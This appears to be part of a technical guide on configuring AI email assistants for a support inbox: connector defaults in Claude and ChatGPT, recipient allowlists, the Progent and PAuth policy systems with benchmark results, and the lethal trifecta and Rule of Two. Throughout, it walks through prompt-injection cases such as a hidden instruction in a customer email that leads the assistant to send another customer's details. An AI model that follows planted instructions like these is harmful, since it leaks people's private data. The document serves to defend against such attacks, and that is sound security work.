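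For Google Workspace organizations that block outside apps, Anthropic instructs administrators to mark Claude as "Trusted". OpenAI's instructions include that option for its own app, but also let administrators approve only the scopes that the enabled actions need. Approving individual scopes takes longer, and the setup breaks whenever a new action needs another scope. This seems worthwhile for a support mailbox, since a sudden failure is also a sign that the platform now requests more access.

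### Whose account the agent uses

Both Claude and ChatGPT normally act through the account of the person who connected the service. Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities* says Claude inherits each person's permissions, so an employee who can't open a file in Google Drive can't open it through Claude either. A support worker who connects a personal work account therefore gives the assistant access to their own mail and the company files they can open.

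Claude Tag lets a team call on Claude in a group chat, and an administrator can attach connectors to the channel, using a shared account they set up. Anthropic explains that Claude can reach whatever that account can reach, "whoever asks", so someone in the channel could get Claude to summarize a document they have no right to open. Hardy's compiler had the same problem with the billing file, but here an administrator creates the situation deliberately and for a good reason, because it saves everyone a separate sign-in.

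ChatGPT gained something similar in September 2026, when OpenAI let team owners turn on a shared connection so that teammates didn't each have to connect the same service. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, makes the builder choose whether a connected tool runs on the credentials of the person chatting or on the builder's own. If a public support chat used the builder's credentials, every customer's request would run with an employee's access.

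ChatGPT administrators can restrict which accounts employees connect. The "Manage domains" setting lists the permitted account domains for each app, so that employees can't connect a private Gmail address to the company's workspace. It does not restrict who can receive email. If the list is empty, accounts from any domain can connect. In the Google Drive controls, by contrast, an explicitly empty list of allowed drives blocks every shared drive.

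### The defaults side by side

The comparison includes OpenClaw because its user is also its administrator and can lift its default restrictions, as Shapira and colleagues did. The Claude and ChatGPT rows are based on the companies' pages in late November and early December 2026, except that The AI Track is the source for what happens when a workspace agent tries to send an email.

| Platform | With no configuration | On a send | Who can change it |
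|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, personal plan | No mail access until the user connects Gmail, then reading without prompts | Asks first, but may send without asking in Auto mode | The user |
| Claude, Team and Enterprise | No mail access until an owner adds the connector and the employee signs in | Same, unless an owner blocks sending or requires approval | An owner, for everyone |
| ChatGPT Business | Most apps on; each member connects an account | May ask or refuse | An administrator, for everyone |
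| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | A selected set of apps on in new workspaces | May ask or refuse | An administrator, for everyone or by role |
| ChatGPT workspace agents | Whatever tools the builder attaches | Asks first | The builder, within workspace policy |
| n8n | No mail access until the builder connects an account, possibly with full access | Sends when the workflow reaches that step | The builder |
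| OpenClaw | Limits on shell and tool use | Depends on the mail tool its owner adds | Whoever runs it |

Under the Claude and ChatGPT defaults, an agent can't access a mailbox until someone connects it. The defaults differ more in how much authority that connection gives the agent and whether a second person has a say in it.

### How defaults change under existing users

A default can also change after somebody has checked it, as happened with Claude's Gmail connector. Android Authority (2026) reported on 19 August that Claude could now send email, whereas before it could summarize messages but not respond to them. Composio's *How to Send and Manage Gmail Emails from Claude*, which predates the update, includes create_draft in its tool list, so Claude could already write drafts. Gmail's drafting scopes also allow sending, so anyone who had connected Claude to draft emails had given it a token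 that could send them, perhaps months before Anthropic built the sending tool.

Google therefore had no reason to show those users a new consent screen for sending alone. Their protection came from the approval default, which set the new tools to require approval. That protection was weaker for anyone using Auto mode. In the directory entry, Anthropic cautions that it doesn't control which tools a connector's developer makes available and can't verify that they won't change.

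For apps that support it, ChatGPT's "New actions" setting lets administrators choose whether actions added later are enabled, enabled only if they are read-only, or disabled. The fail-safe option is "Disable new actions", but it affects only future actions, so administrators still have to review existing ones by hand.

Administrators can approve some Microsoft permissions before ChatGPT offers the actions that use them. OpenAI marks these actions as "Upcoming" in its permission review. Approval doesn't turn an action on when it becomes available, because a separate ChatGPT setting controls that. But it removes one of the two checks, and the administrator may have forgotten the approval by the time the action appears.

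Providers also change plan settings. According to the 8 June entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), "App permissions" replaced the earlier consent setting where the new setting was available. The new default, "Important actions", let ChatGPT read from apps automatically but required it to ask before actions with a meaningful outside effect. The July administrator guide listed four options: "Always ask", "Any changes", "Important actions" and "Never ask". By December, three of those names were gone. A company policy that told administrators to select "Any changes" would have named an option that no longer existed, so it's safer for a policy to describe the behavior the company wants, such as "ask before every send", than to name a setting.

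Some features turn on automatically unless an administrator opts out. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that carries out longer tasks across connected apps and files, on 9 July. On web and mobile, it was off for Enterprise and Edu workspaces during a two-week preview, then turned on for those that hadn't opted out. Existing app access and approval settings still applied to the agent, which limited the effect of the change.

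Other additions stayed off until an administrator turned them on. In August, OpenAI let Work start a task automatically whenever a new Gmail message arrived, which is close to what a support inbox needs, but left the permission off by default. The release notes from June to late October don't appear to announce the change to the selected set of apps, so an administrator who relied on the notes would know about Work but could easily have missed the new starting set.

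### Whether a default counts as authorization

Suppose the support assistant emails a customer's details to the wrong person, and the company finds that sending was on by default and nobody had changed the setting. The provider can argue that the company authorized sending. Anthropic tells users that connecting a service means "granting Claude permission to access and potentially modify data" in it. An employee accepted a consent screen that mentioned sending, the provider had documented the default, and an owner could have changed it in a minute. Somebody has to be responsible for the settings, and only the company knows what its inbox is for.

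The counterargument is that leaving a setting unchanged is a decision only if the person knew about the setting. An employee who connected Claude in May to draft replies agreed to a product that could not send email, and did nothing in August to change that agreement. Katie Jacobs Stanton had connected her mailbox to Instinct but still expected to see an email before it went out in her name, and it's hard to find the point at which she agreed to the message.

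Some ChatGPT plugins let a user trade assets through a financial provider. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* treats installing the plugin, authorizing the provider, confirming the transaction and executing it as separate steps. Each trade needs its own confirmation, and "a saved app permission is not standing permission to trade". OpenAI doesn't apply this rule to email, so where an app supports "Allow all actions", a saved permission is standing permission to send.

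There are reasons to treat trades and emails differently. A trade has a price, a regulated company on the other side and usually a larger loss if it goes wrong, while most emails are harmless and a support inbox sends hundreds of them. But an email is just as hard to take back, and the person it harms may not be the one who saved the permission. An unchanged default setting is weak evidence that anyone approved a particular email. It's also not a good excuse for the company, because Dana gets the same message from the same address whether or not someone thought about the settings.

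There is a serious case for permissive defaults, because people connect an assistant to their mail to have it do something. A writer at Composio, a company that sells connectors, called Claude's earlier Gmail tools "practically useless" because they couldn't send or delete. He recommended his employer's alternative, which has more than 61 tools, seven of them destructive. That is a sales pitch, but it also shows that a strict default can lead users who find the official connector too limited to replace it with a far more powerful one.

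Approval prompts have a similar drawback. Claude Code originally required approval for every file write and shell command. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* notes that this interrupted longer tasks and that some developers disabled the permission controls altogether to avoid it. A ChatGPT task triggered by a new support email pauses at any action that needs approval until someone reviews it, so a customer who writes at 3 a.m. waits until the office opens.

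These are good arguments for letting an assistant read a ticket and write a draft without asking, but they are weaker for sending the draft, because a wrong guess then reaches someone outside the company. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults also applies here, since a loose default may go unnoticed until a customer complains.

### From defaults to an explicit configuration

A company can avoid most of the dispute by deciding each setting itself and recording who decided, for what purpose, and when they will look at it again. Suppose the company with the support inbox uses Gmail and a Claude Team plan. Maya runs IT and is an owner of the Claude account, and Luis runs support. On 7 December 2026 they go through the settings together:

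| Setting | Default | New value | Purpose | Owner | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail connector | Off until an owner adds it | On | Answering support email | Maya | 1 March |
| Connected account | Whichever account the employee uses | The support inbox's own account | Keeping staff mail out of reach | Maya | 1 March |
| get_message, get_thread | Always allow | Always allow | Reading the open ticket | Luis | 1 March |
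| search_threads | Always allow | Needs approval | Finding the same customer's earlier messages | Luis | 11 January |
| create_draft | Needs approval | Always allow | Preparing a reply for an employee to read | Luis | 11 January |
| reply | Needs approval, except in Auto mode | Needs approval for everyone | Answering the person who wrote | Luis | 11 January |
| send_message, forward | Needs approval, except in Auto mode | Blocked | No support task needs them | Maya | 1 March |
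| create_filter and the trash tools | Needs approval | Blocked | No support task needs them | Maya | 1 March |
| Mode | Depends on the product | Manual | Making sure a person sees each reply | Luis | 11 January |

Two of these settings were loosened or left loose, which is as much a part of the exercise as blocking. A draft stays in the mailbox, so requiring approval to create one only adds a click. Search now requires approval because the connector searches the whole mailbox, and an employee can quickly see whether the assistant is looking for Dana's address or the word "password". If employees are approving the same harmless search forty times a day, Luis can reconsider the setting on 11 January.

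The value for reply looks the same as the default, but it is an approval requirement from the organization, so it still applies in Auto mode, when the default stops applying. Maya should confirm this by turning on Auto mode and having the assistant answer a test ticket, because the two are easy to confuse in a settings menu. She blocks create_filter outright because a filter would keep working long after an employee approved it.

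The table doesn't narrow the token's scope, so the token still allows sending, and the record should list this as a known gap. The settings also apply to whole tools, so they can't stop a reply just because it has an extra cc address. That requires a per-call rule or an employee who notices the address before approving.

An owner's tool settings apply to everyone in the organization who uses the connector, so if the finance team also uses Claude for email, blocking send_message for support blocks it for finance too. On the Enterprise plan, the company can avoid this with custom roles, which Anthropic says can narrow the organization's policy but not widen it. Maya would leave the organization's setting at the loosest value any team needs and use a role to restrict the support staff. Claude then applies the stricter of the two.

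In ChatGPT, by contrast, an employee with several ordinary custom roles has had a permission since August 2026 if any one of those roles grants it. "Off" denies access only through that role. For example, a support worker whose "Support" role has apps off can still use apps if the worker also has an "All staff" role that inherits an "on" setting from the workspace. Overlapping mail grants in Exchange combine the same way. An administrator who wants to remove a permission therefore has to find every role that grants it.

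The rest of Maya's table has rough equivalents in ChatGPT. She would enable only the Gmail actions that read and reply, set "New actions" to "Disable new actions", choose "Allow read actions" so that ChatGPT asks before every change, and limit connected accounts to the company's domain. She should do this before anyone connects the support mailbox, so that the consent request reflects the shorter list of actions. It is harder to let ChatGPT create drafts without a prompt but ask before each reply, because the approval setting applies to the whole app.

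Settings can look right and still fail, so the company needs to test them. OpenAI advises administrators to have a member test one permitted item and one restricted item with fresh requests after each change. For the support assistant, the member would ask it to answer a test ticket and then to send a new message to an outside address. An ordinary employee should run the test. On Claude's Enterprise plan, role limits apply only to members whose role is "Custom", and Anthropic notes that an owner testing with their own account may not see what those members see.

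The scheduled reviews catch changes in the company's needs, such as a new courier or a second support team. They are less reliable for catching changes by the provider, which can come the day after a review. To catch some of these sooner, Maya can save the list of 24 tools with the record and compare it with the current list about once a week. If a new tool appears, she adds a row for it and blocks the tool until Luis can name a ticket that needs it.

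## Rules on recipients, contents and number of messages

A per-call rule checks a call's arguments, so it can treat a reply to Dana differently from one that also copies in a stranger, which the settings in Maya's table can't do. When the model proposes a call, the host passes the tool's name and arguments to a short program outside the model. The program checks them against a list of conditions and returns a decision to allow the call, refuse it, or escalate it to a person.

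### A policy for send_email

Suppose the company runs its own host and gives the assistant the full send_email tool. A first policy might look like this:

```
allowed_recipients = {ticket.sender, "claims@courier.example"}
allowed_files      = {"returns-form-id", "size-guide-id"}

def check(call):
    everyone = call.to + call.cc + call.bcc
    if (call.tool == "send_email"
        and len(everyone) > 0
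        and all(a in allowed_recipients for a in everyone)
        and all(f in allowed_files for f in call.attachments)
        and recipients_today + len(everyone) <= 300):
        return "allow"
    return "refuse"
```

The policy puts the "to", "cc" and "bcc" addresses into one list because the mail system delivers to all three. The two permitted addresses are the one from the open ticket and, for lost parcels, the courier's claims desk. The attachment rule identifies files by ID because an agent that can save files could rename a customer list "returns-form.pdf".

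The daily cap counts recipients, and the host must check and increase the count in a single step. Otherwise, ten calls that arrive together when the count is 299 could all pass. A second counter, kept per ticket, would limit repeated answers to the same customer. The last line makes refusal the default, so the program also refuses calls to tools that have no rule.

Here are five calls and their results:

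| Proposed call | Result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| To Dana: her parcel arrives on Thursday | Allow | Yes |
| To Dana, with an unknown address in "bcc" | Refuse | Yes |
| To Dana, with the customer list attached | Refuse | Yes |
| To Dana's work address, as she asked in her message | Refuse | No, the request is legitimate |
| To Mallory, who opened the ticket, with twenty other customers' messages in the body | Allow | No, the reply leaks their data |

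The refusal of Dana's work address is hard to fix in code. The rule could accept any address that appears in the customer's message, but an attacker can put an address in a message too. The practical answer is to escalate the request and let an employee decide.

Mallory's call passes because she opened the ticket. A length limit would block an email containing twenty copied messages but not an email containing one. The program could also search the body for other customers' names and order numbers, which would catch a plain copy but could miss text the model has paraphrased or encoded. Blocking the assistant's access to the other tickets, or using rules that track where data came from, would be more reliable.

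### How allowlists fail

Allowlists probably fail most often because a legitimate recipient is missing from them. *AgentDojo*, a widely used benchmark, gives agents office and banking tasks with text planted in their data to redirect them. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a test that added an allowlist of known payees to the benchmark's banking tools. Two recent models, one of them Gemini 3 Flash, had completed every task when not under attack. With the list in place, they completed 80%, because it blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. If one blocked payment lowered the score by 20 points, the test had only about five such tasks, too few to make the percentage a reliable basis for planning.

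The list also brought no measurable gain in security, since the attack had already failed against both models in all 20 cases. It blocked seven calls that would have served the attacker, so the planted text still had some effect on the models. For a company that uses a recent model, an allowlist may cause wrong refusals every week and help only on the rare day when the model is fooled.

An allowlist can also be too broad. If a company allows all of gmail.com because many customers use it, anyone with a free Gmail account is a permitted recipient. A permitted address may belong to a mailing list that forwards to outsiders. A carelessly written rule that accepts any address containing "example.com" also accepts dana@example.com.attacker.net.

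An email can carry a "Reply-To" address that differs from the sender's. If the helpdesk stores that address as the ticket's sender, an attacker can forge a message from Dana and have the answer about her order sent elsewhere. Comparing the stored address with the one in Dana's customer record would prevent this.

Finally, the rule has to apply to the message that is sent. Ma and Schmid (2026) point out in *SecureClaw* that checking arguments achieves little if the agent can reach the mail service another way. Some tools, such as `send_pending_replies()`, also have no arguments for a recipient rule to check.

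In one design, only one trusted program can call the email service. The policy engine ties its approval to a cryptographic code computed from the whole request, including the caller, the session, the recipient and the channel. The trusted program recomputes the code before sending, and if the recipient has changed since the check, the codes differ and the program doesn't send the message. The design wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp, because the program that sent the mail also added the hidden address.

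### Progent's policy language

Writing these checks in ordinary code works for one tool, but it gets harder to review as the number of tools grows. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, offer a small language for the purpose. Each rule names a tool, states whether it allows or forbids a call, and lists conditions on the arguments. The conditions can compare values, look for a value in a list, measure a list's length or match a text pattern, and "and", "or" and "not" combine them. Part of the support policy would look roughly like this:

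```
forbid send_email when { not (bcc.length == 0) },
  fallback return "Remove the bcc recipients."

allow send_email when { to == "dana@example.com"
                        and attachments.length == 0 }
```

For each call, Progent checks the tool's "forbid" rules before its "allow" rules and applies the first one whose conditions hold. If no rule applies, it blocks the call. A message to Dana with a bcc recipient satisfies both rules above, and Progent blocks it because it reaches the "forbid" rule first. Every condition refers to the current call's arguments, so the language cannot express a daily cap. The host would have to keep that count separately.

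When Progent blocks a call, its fallback can stop the agent, ask the user to decide, or return an error message. By default, it returns a message that gives the reason and tells the agent to continue the user's task by other means. An agent that added a needless bcc can then drop it and try again, but an agent under an attacker's influence gets the same help. Ma and Schmid's system returns less information. It sends one of several fixed messages, which give a reason code and a safe next step, such as saving a draft for approval.

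Progent can also combine a fixed company policy with a policy for the current task. It checks the company policy first and consults the task policy only if no company rule applies. Shi and colleagues state that the two policies together allow only what the company policy allows, but their algorithm guarantees less than that. A task policy can't restore a call that the company forbids, but it can allow a call that the company's rules don't cover. It also can't restrict a call that the company policy explicitly allows. If the company wrote "allow send_email to any customer", a stricter rule for Dana's ticket would have no effect. The company should therefore write its permanent email rules as "forbid" rules.

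### Policies that a model writes

A general assistant gets a different request every time, and nobody can write a policy for each one, so Progent has a language model write them. Before the agent starts, the model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes rules for the tools and arguments the task seems to need.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

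1. The initial policy allows only a search for that email, with the sender and subject fixed.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack. The model proposes adding tools for reading email, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack.
3. The lookup returns the name "alice". The model proposes limiting Slack messages to that recipient.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. If the model falls for it, it proposes adding send_email.

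The second and fourth steps look alike, since in both of them text from an email leads to a request for more tools. Progent therefore doesn't rely on the model to judge its own updates. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Then Progent applies this test to a proposed policy P′:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P): apply the update automatically

Otherwise: ask for approval

A solver, a program that can prove statements in formal logic, compares the old and new policies. It would pass the change that limits Slack messages to "alice", because the old policy already permitted every call the new one allows. It would hold the change that adds send_email. Consent is therefore required only when an update adds to the agent's permissions. The solver can prove that an update adds permissions, but not whether the user would want them, so somebody or something still has to approve or deny them.

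Progent also limits when the model reads untrusted text. The model first decides whether a tool call could justify an update, based on the user's request and the call alone. It reads the result only if the call could justify one.

### Test results

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work, and 629 attack cases. Each case plants an attacker's goal in something the agent reads while it works on a task. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. Testers also count how many user tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack.

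Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and they report that the agent stayed about as useful as before. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved malicious tools with names and descriptions similar to those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules reduced attack success on that benchmark to zero. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, which already resisted most attacks, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 6.8% to 0.5%.

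The main tests approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% attack success rate is impressive under those conditions, but it doesn't test the solver's guarantee, because nothing blocked the additions that the solver flagged. The protection came mostly from the policy model, which wrote narrow rules and was rarely misled by the planted text. The initial policy, without updates, reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. The reviewer's workload was modest because only 6% of updates were expansions.

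An independent rerun was less favorable. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, ran Progent on AgentDojo with three agent models and had GPT-4.1 write the policies. The table gives each result without Progent and then with it:

| Agent model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 11.5% | 82.7% → 78.2% | 59.8% → 57.6% |
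| Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% → 5.4% | 87.0% → 82.1% | 72.0% → 70.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% → 8.0% | 29.8% → 31.8% | 24.6% → 32.0% |

Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized open model, is the only agent here from 2026. The models that Shi and colleagues used date from 2025 or earlier. The reduction therefore also appears on one newer model, though at 5.4% rather than 1.0%. How much Progent would add to the strongest models of 2026 is still unknown, and the *aiAuthZ* result suggests that this might be hard to measure with this attack, because some recent models already resist it.

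Part of the gap between 1.0% and 11.5% may come from scoring. Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks that only try to make the agent recommend a different hotel, which no rule on tool calls could prevent. AgentDojo pairs each attack with every task in its group, so those two account for about 40 of the 629 cases. Shi and colleagues also corrected one Slack attack by hand, because the benchmark counted it as successful even when Progent had blocked the call. Hempel and colleagues report results for all 629 cases, but they ran each configuration only once and were comparing Progent with their own system, so their figures aren't conclusive either.

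The choice of tasks affects the results more than the scoring does. In AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, agents have to work out what to do as they go. Hempel and colleagues report its finding that an agent running GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks without a defense and 6.7% with Progent. Attack success fell from 37.8% to 1.7%, but an agent that does so little is easy to protect. Progent can widen its policy during a task, so the results probably depend on how the testers handled requests for more permissions. A support inbox is much closer to AgentDojo's fixed tasks than to AgentDyn's open-ended ones.

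Attackers can also adapt their planted instructions to get past a defense. In AutoDojo, a model rewrites each one over six rounds. For GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo reports attack success of 52.4% without a defense and 7.7% with Progent, and the agent completed nearly as many tasks with Progent as without it. Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks, including planted instructions for the policy model to permit the attacker's tools, and found only small increases in attack success.

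AgentDojo's tool filter is a simpler measure that comes surprisingly close. A model picks the tools a task needs before the agent starts, and the host removes the rest. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recomputes the filter's results from the benchmark's published logs for 76 tasks. With an older version of GPT-4o, the filter brought attack success down to 6.5%, and the agent completed 69.7% of tasks, compared with 67.1% without it. Shi and colleagues found that the agent completed fewer tasks and more attacks succeeded with the filter than with Progent. Both findings could be right, because the studies used different versions of the model and different sets of tasks.

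The filter works when the attacker needs a tool that the task doesn't. In a support inbox every task involves sending email, so a filter would always leave send_email available, and a rule on the recipient has to provide the protection instead.

### PAuth: permissions from the wording of a task

Progent uses a model to predict which calls a task might need. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, a system meant to replace broad OAuth scopes, which tries to derive the exact calls from the user's words. Rich Authorization Requests can specify a recipient and an amount, but only if somebody knows the values in advance.

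Their example is a user who asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. PAuth handles it as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
3. Ordinary code extracts the part of the program that determines the bank's own call. For Chase, this is a transfer to the Citi account of the balance divided by four, on condition that the balance exceeds 1,000.
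4. The agent requests the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope" that also records which call produced the figure.
5. The agent requests the transfer and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, checks that 1,200 > 1,000, computes 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300 and compares the result with the requested amount.

Chase accepts a transfer of $300 to the Citi account. If a prompt injection makes the agent request $301 or name another recipient, Chase asks the user about that specific payment. The permission covers only the task, and the user doesn't have to approve each intermediate step.

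Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks by changing an argument, using a different tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and asked the user about them. It let 71 of the 100 tasks run without a question in their original wording, and all 100 after the team rewrote the unclear ones. GPT-4.1 did most of the work of translating tasks into programs, and three other models, including Gemini 3 Flash, also produced correct programs for the subsets they were given. Translation cost an average of $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model.

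### Ambiguous and manipulated wording

The 29 tasks that needed rewriting left out details that the agent had to find. In one, the agent had to add a new colleague "to the necessary channels" on Slack. The new version gave her name and address and listed the two channels. When PAuth can't compute a value from the text, it inserts a placeholder that no real value matches, so the call goes to the user. Vague wording therefore leads to more questions for the user without widening the agent's permissions.

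An ambiguous request can still widen the agent's permissions if the model settles on one reading. Suppose an employee writes, "Let everyone on Dana's order know about the delay." That could mean just Dana and the person receiving the parcel, or also the supplier and the courier. If the model writes a program that emails every contact in the order record, each email counts as matching the task. PAuth assumes that the wording is unambiguous and leaves the agent and user to clear up any doubts beforehand. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in Progent, where an ambiguous request can produce a policy with more privilege than the task needs.

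Attackers can exploit the step in which an agent clarifies a task. Sharma and colleagues describe a user who wants a bank balance sent to the third email address in a contacts file. The server can't predict that address, so the agent may look it up, write it into the task and highlight it for the user to confirm. An attacker who controls the agent can insert their own address instead. Once the user signs, the server accepts an email to that address as what the task requires. PAuth's guarantee assumes that users carefully review every task before they submit it, but people who approve many tasks a day won't always do that.

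An attacker could also target the text that the translating model reads. Sharma and colleagues argue that nobody can inject instructions into this model because it has no access to outside data. But it receives tool descriptions from every connected server, and a malicious server could hide instructions in its own. The 634 calls didn't include this attack, since they all departed from the task after PAuth had already derived the rules.

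Both systems also depend on the right person having written the request. Emails to a support inbox come from strangers. If the company treated each email as the task, a sender could make a precise request, such as "Send me the text of the last twenty tickets," and a model would write a policy that permits it. The company has to set the task itself and treat the customer's message as untrusted data.

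### Choosing between the three kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Effort | Wrong refusals | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Someone writes a rule for each tool and maintains the lists | One new payee cut task completion from 100% to 80% in a very small test | Predictable, but limited to dangers the author thought of |
| Model-written (Progent) | Model calls for each task, plus approval of the updates that add permissions | 4 to 5 points fewer tasks completed with GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.6-35B; nearly all lost on open-ended tasks | 1.0% to 11.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded |
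| Task-derived (PAuth) | Users word tasks fully, and each service or a proxy in front of it has to support the system | 29 of 100 tasks needed a question before rewording | All 634 altered calls stopped, with the task text itself left intact |

For the support inbox, the hand-written rule is the best choice. The task barely changes, the ticket supplies the recipient, and an employee can read the whole policy in a minute. It also avoids relying on one language model to restrain another when the same text might fool both. The case for model-written rules is stronger for a general assistant, provided that the company's own "forbid" rules override them and somebody reviews the expansions.

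PAuth is the most precise of the three for payments, where the server can compute the right amount. It fits email less well because a model composes the text of a support reply, so no server can compute it from the task. Judging by how PAuth treats such values, every reply to Dana would need the user's approval, which the company could get from an ordinary approval setting.

### Parameter constraints in ChatGPT

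Companies don't always have to build the check themselves. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes "Parameter Constraints", which let Enterprise administrators limit the values that ChatGPT passes to a tool. One example restricts the "to" field of a send_email action to approved domains. Others restrict file sharing to a company's own domain, email searches to messages from approved senders, and a GitHub action to the organization's own repositories. ChatGPT receives information about the constraints before it makes a call, so it can explain a limit to the user and help rephrase the request.

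The email example names only the "to" field. An administrator who copied it without adding constraints for "cc" and "bcc" might leave both open, so a message could reach an outsider even though its "to" address satisfied the rule. The administrator can check this with three test messages, each with an outside address in a different field.

OpenAI's examples all use fixed values or patterns, so none of them can take the permitted address from the open ticket. They also don't count messages. To do either, the company would need its own MCP server, with code that looks up the ticket and counts messages before it passes anything to the mail provider.

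The white paper also describes a "Domain Restriction" for Gmail, Outlook and other apps, which it says can "restrict external calls to approved domains". Administrators set it through the "Manage domains" menu, which, according to OpenAI's later guide, limits the accounts employees connect. The setting therefore doesn't appear to limit where email can go, and administrators need a parameter constraint to restrict recipients.

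OpenAI states that product surfaces added later will inherit the same administrative controls once they reach general availability for Enterprise. That should cover workspace agents, but a test email to an outside domain would be better evidence. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate controls. According to the white paper, the rules for custom MCP connectors in ChatGPT don't directly govern Codex on the command line or in a code editor. If an employee connects the same mail server to both, a recipient constraint set in ChatGPT won't apply to email sent through Codex unless the server also checks the recipient.

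## Permissions that depend on what the agent has read

Suppose Mallory emails the support inbox about a late parcel and hides in the message an instruction to include Dana's address and order history in the answer. The assistant may look up customer records and reply to whoever opened the ticket. It follows the instruction, looks up Dana's record and sends the details to Mallory. The company meant to allow both calls, and a rule limiting recipients would allow the reply because Mallory opened the ticket. The harm comes from combining the two calls at a stranger's request. To prevent this, the host has to consider what the assistant has already read when deciding whether to allow a call.

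### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave the dangerous combination its usual name. An agent has the lethal trifecta if it has all of these:

- "access to your private data"
- "exposure to untrusted content", meaning any way for text or images that an attacker controls to reach the model
- a means to "externally communicate in a way that could be used to steal your data"

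Access to a mailbox is enough to expose an agent to untrusted content, since anyone can send email to it. In Willison's example, a message asks the assistant to forward its user's password reset emails and then delete them. *Agentic Email* points out that an attacker could take over accounts this way. A support inbox poses the same risk if the company used its address to register an account with a supplier.

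Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent must have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it "can process untrustworthy inputs"
- B: it "can have access to sensitive systems or private data"
- C: it "can change state or communicate externally"

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context partway through, Meta doesn't allow the agent to run autonomously. At a minimum, the agent needs supervision, through a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

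The Rule of Two covers more than the lethal trifecta because property C includes making changes. An agent that reads strangers' mail and can delete the inbox, but can't send anything out, doesn't have the trifecta but still breaks the Rule of Two. An attacker could use such an agent to destroy the company's mail.

### What the support assistant would have to give up

The support assistant has all three properties. Removing any one would stop Mallory, at a different cost each time:

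| Property removed | What the assistant loses | Why Mallory's attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| A, untrusted input | Reading messages from customers it has no reason to trust | The hidden instruction never reaches the model |
| B, private data | Looking up orders and earlier messages | The assistant has nothing of Dana's to send |
| C, sending and changing | Replying without an employee's approval | An employee can stop the reply, if they notice the leak |

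Removing A would defeat the purpose of the inbox. Without B, the assistant could explain the returns policy but couldn't tell Dana where her parcel is. The remaining option is to restrict C. Meta's version lets an email agent write to trusted recipients without approval, but the person who opened the ticket doesn't count as trusted, because they may be the attacker. The reply-only tool therefore doesn't satisfy the rule, although it works well against forwarding to outsiders.

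The company can also narrow B. If the host fills in the ticket number on every lookup, and the lookup returns only that customer's records, Mallory's hidden instruction can get her only her own data. This requires a fresh context for each ticket, so that nothing from Dana's conversation remains, and a check that the sender is the customer. The assistant still has all three properties by Meta's wording, since Mallory's records are private too. But a successful injection does much less damage, and Dana still gets an immediate answer.

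### Whether a useful email assistant can do without one

One objection to Meta's rule is that people want an email assistant because it reads their mail, uses what it finds and replies. Claude already does all of this through its Gmail connector. Meta concedes that some popular uses won't fit the rule well, such as background processes where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

One option is to accept a weaker assistant. *Agentic Email* describes someone whose agent has read-only access to mail and no internet connection. The agent drafts replies in a plain text file, so that nothing can hide in the formatting, and a person reviews them. The article describes this agent as far less capable. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* similarly recommends leaving approval on for Claude.

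Another option is to change the agent's permissions partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. This suits research tasks, where the agent gathers public material first. In a support inbox, the assistant could no longer send email once it opened Dana's order, so an employee would have to send the reply anyway.

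The danger may be overstated. *Agentic Email* acknowledged in February 2026 that its author had heard of no major breach from agents handling email, and that the warning might be alarmist. But the practice had only recently become common, so the lack of a known breach is weak evidence, and researchers had already demonstrated the attack on several products.

Even when read strictly, the Rule of Two doesn't address some problems, and Meta's list of these includes agent mistakes, invented facts, spam and excessive privileges. An assistant with only two of the properties could still wrongly tell Dana that her parcel had arrived.

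### Data can leave without an email

An agent without send_email may still be able to communicate externally. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot attack, private data left through a link, so a rule on outgoing mail would have had no send_email call to inspect. Christodorescu and colleagues classify the case as a failure of least privilege, complete mediation (checking every access) and secure information flow.

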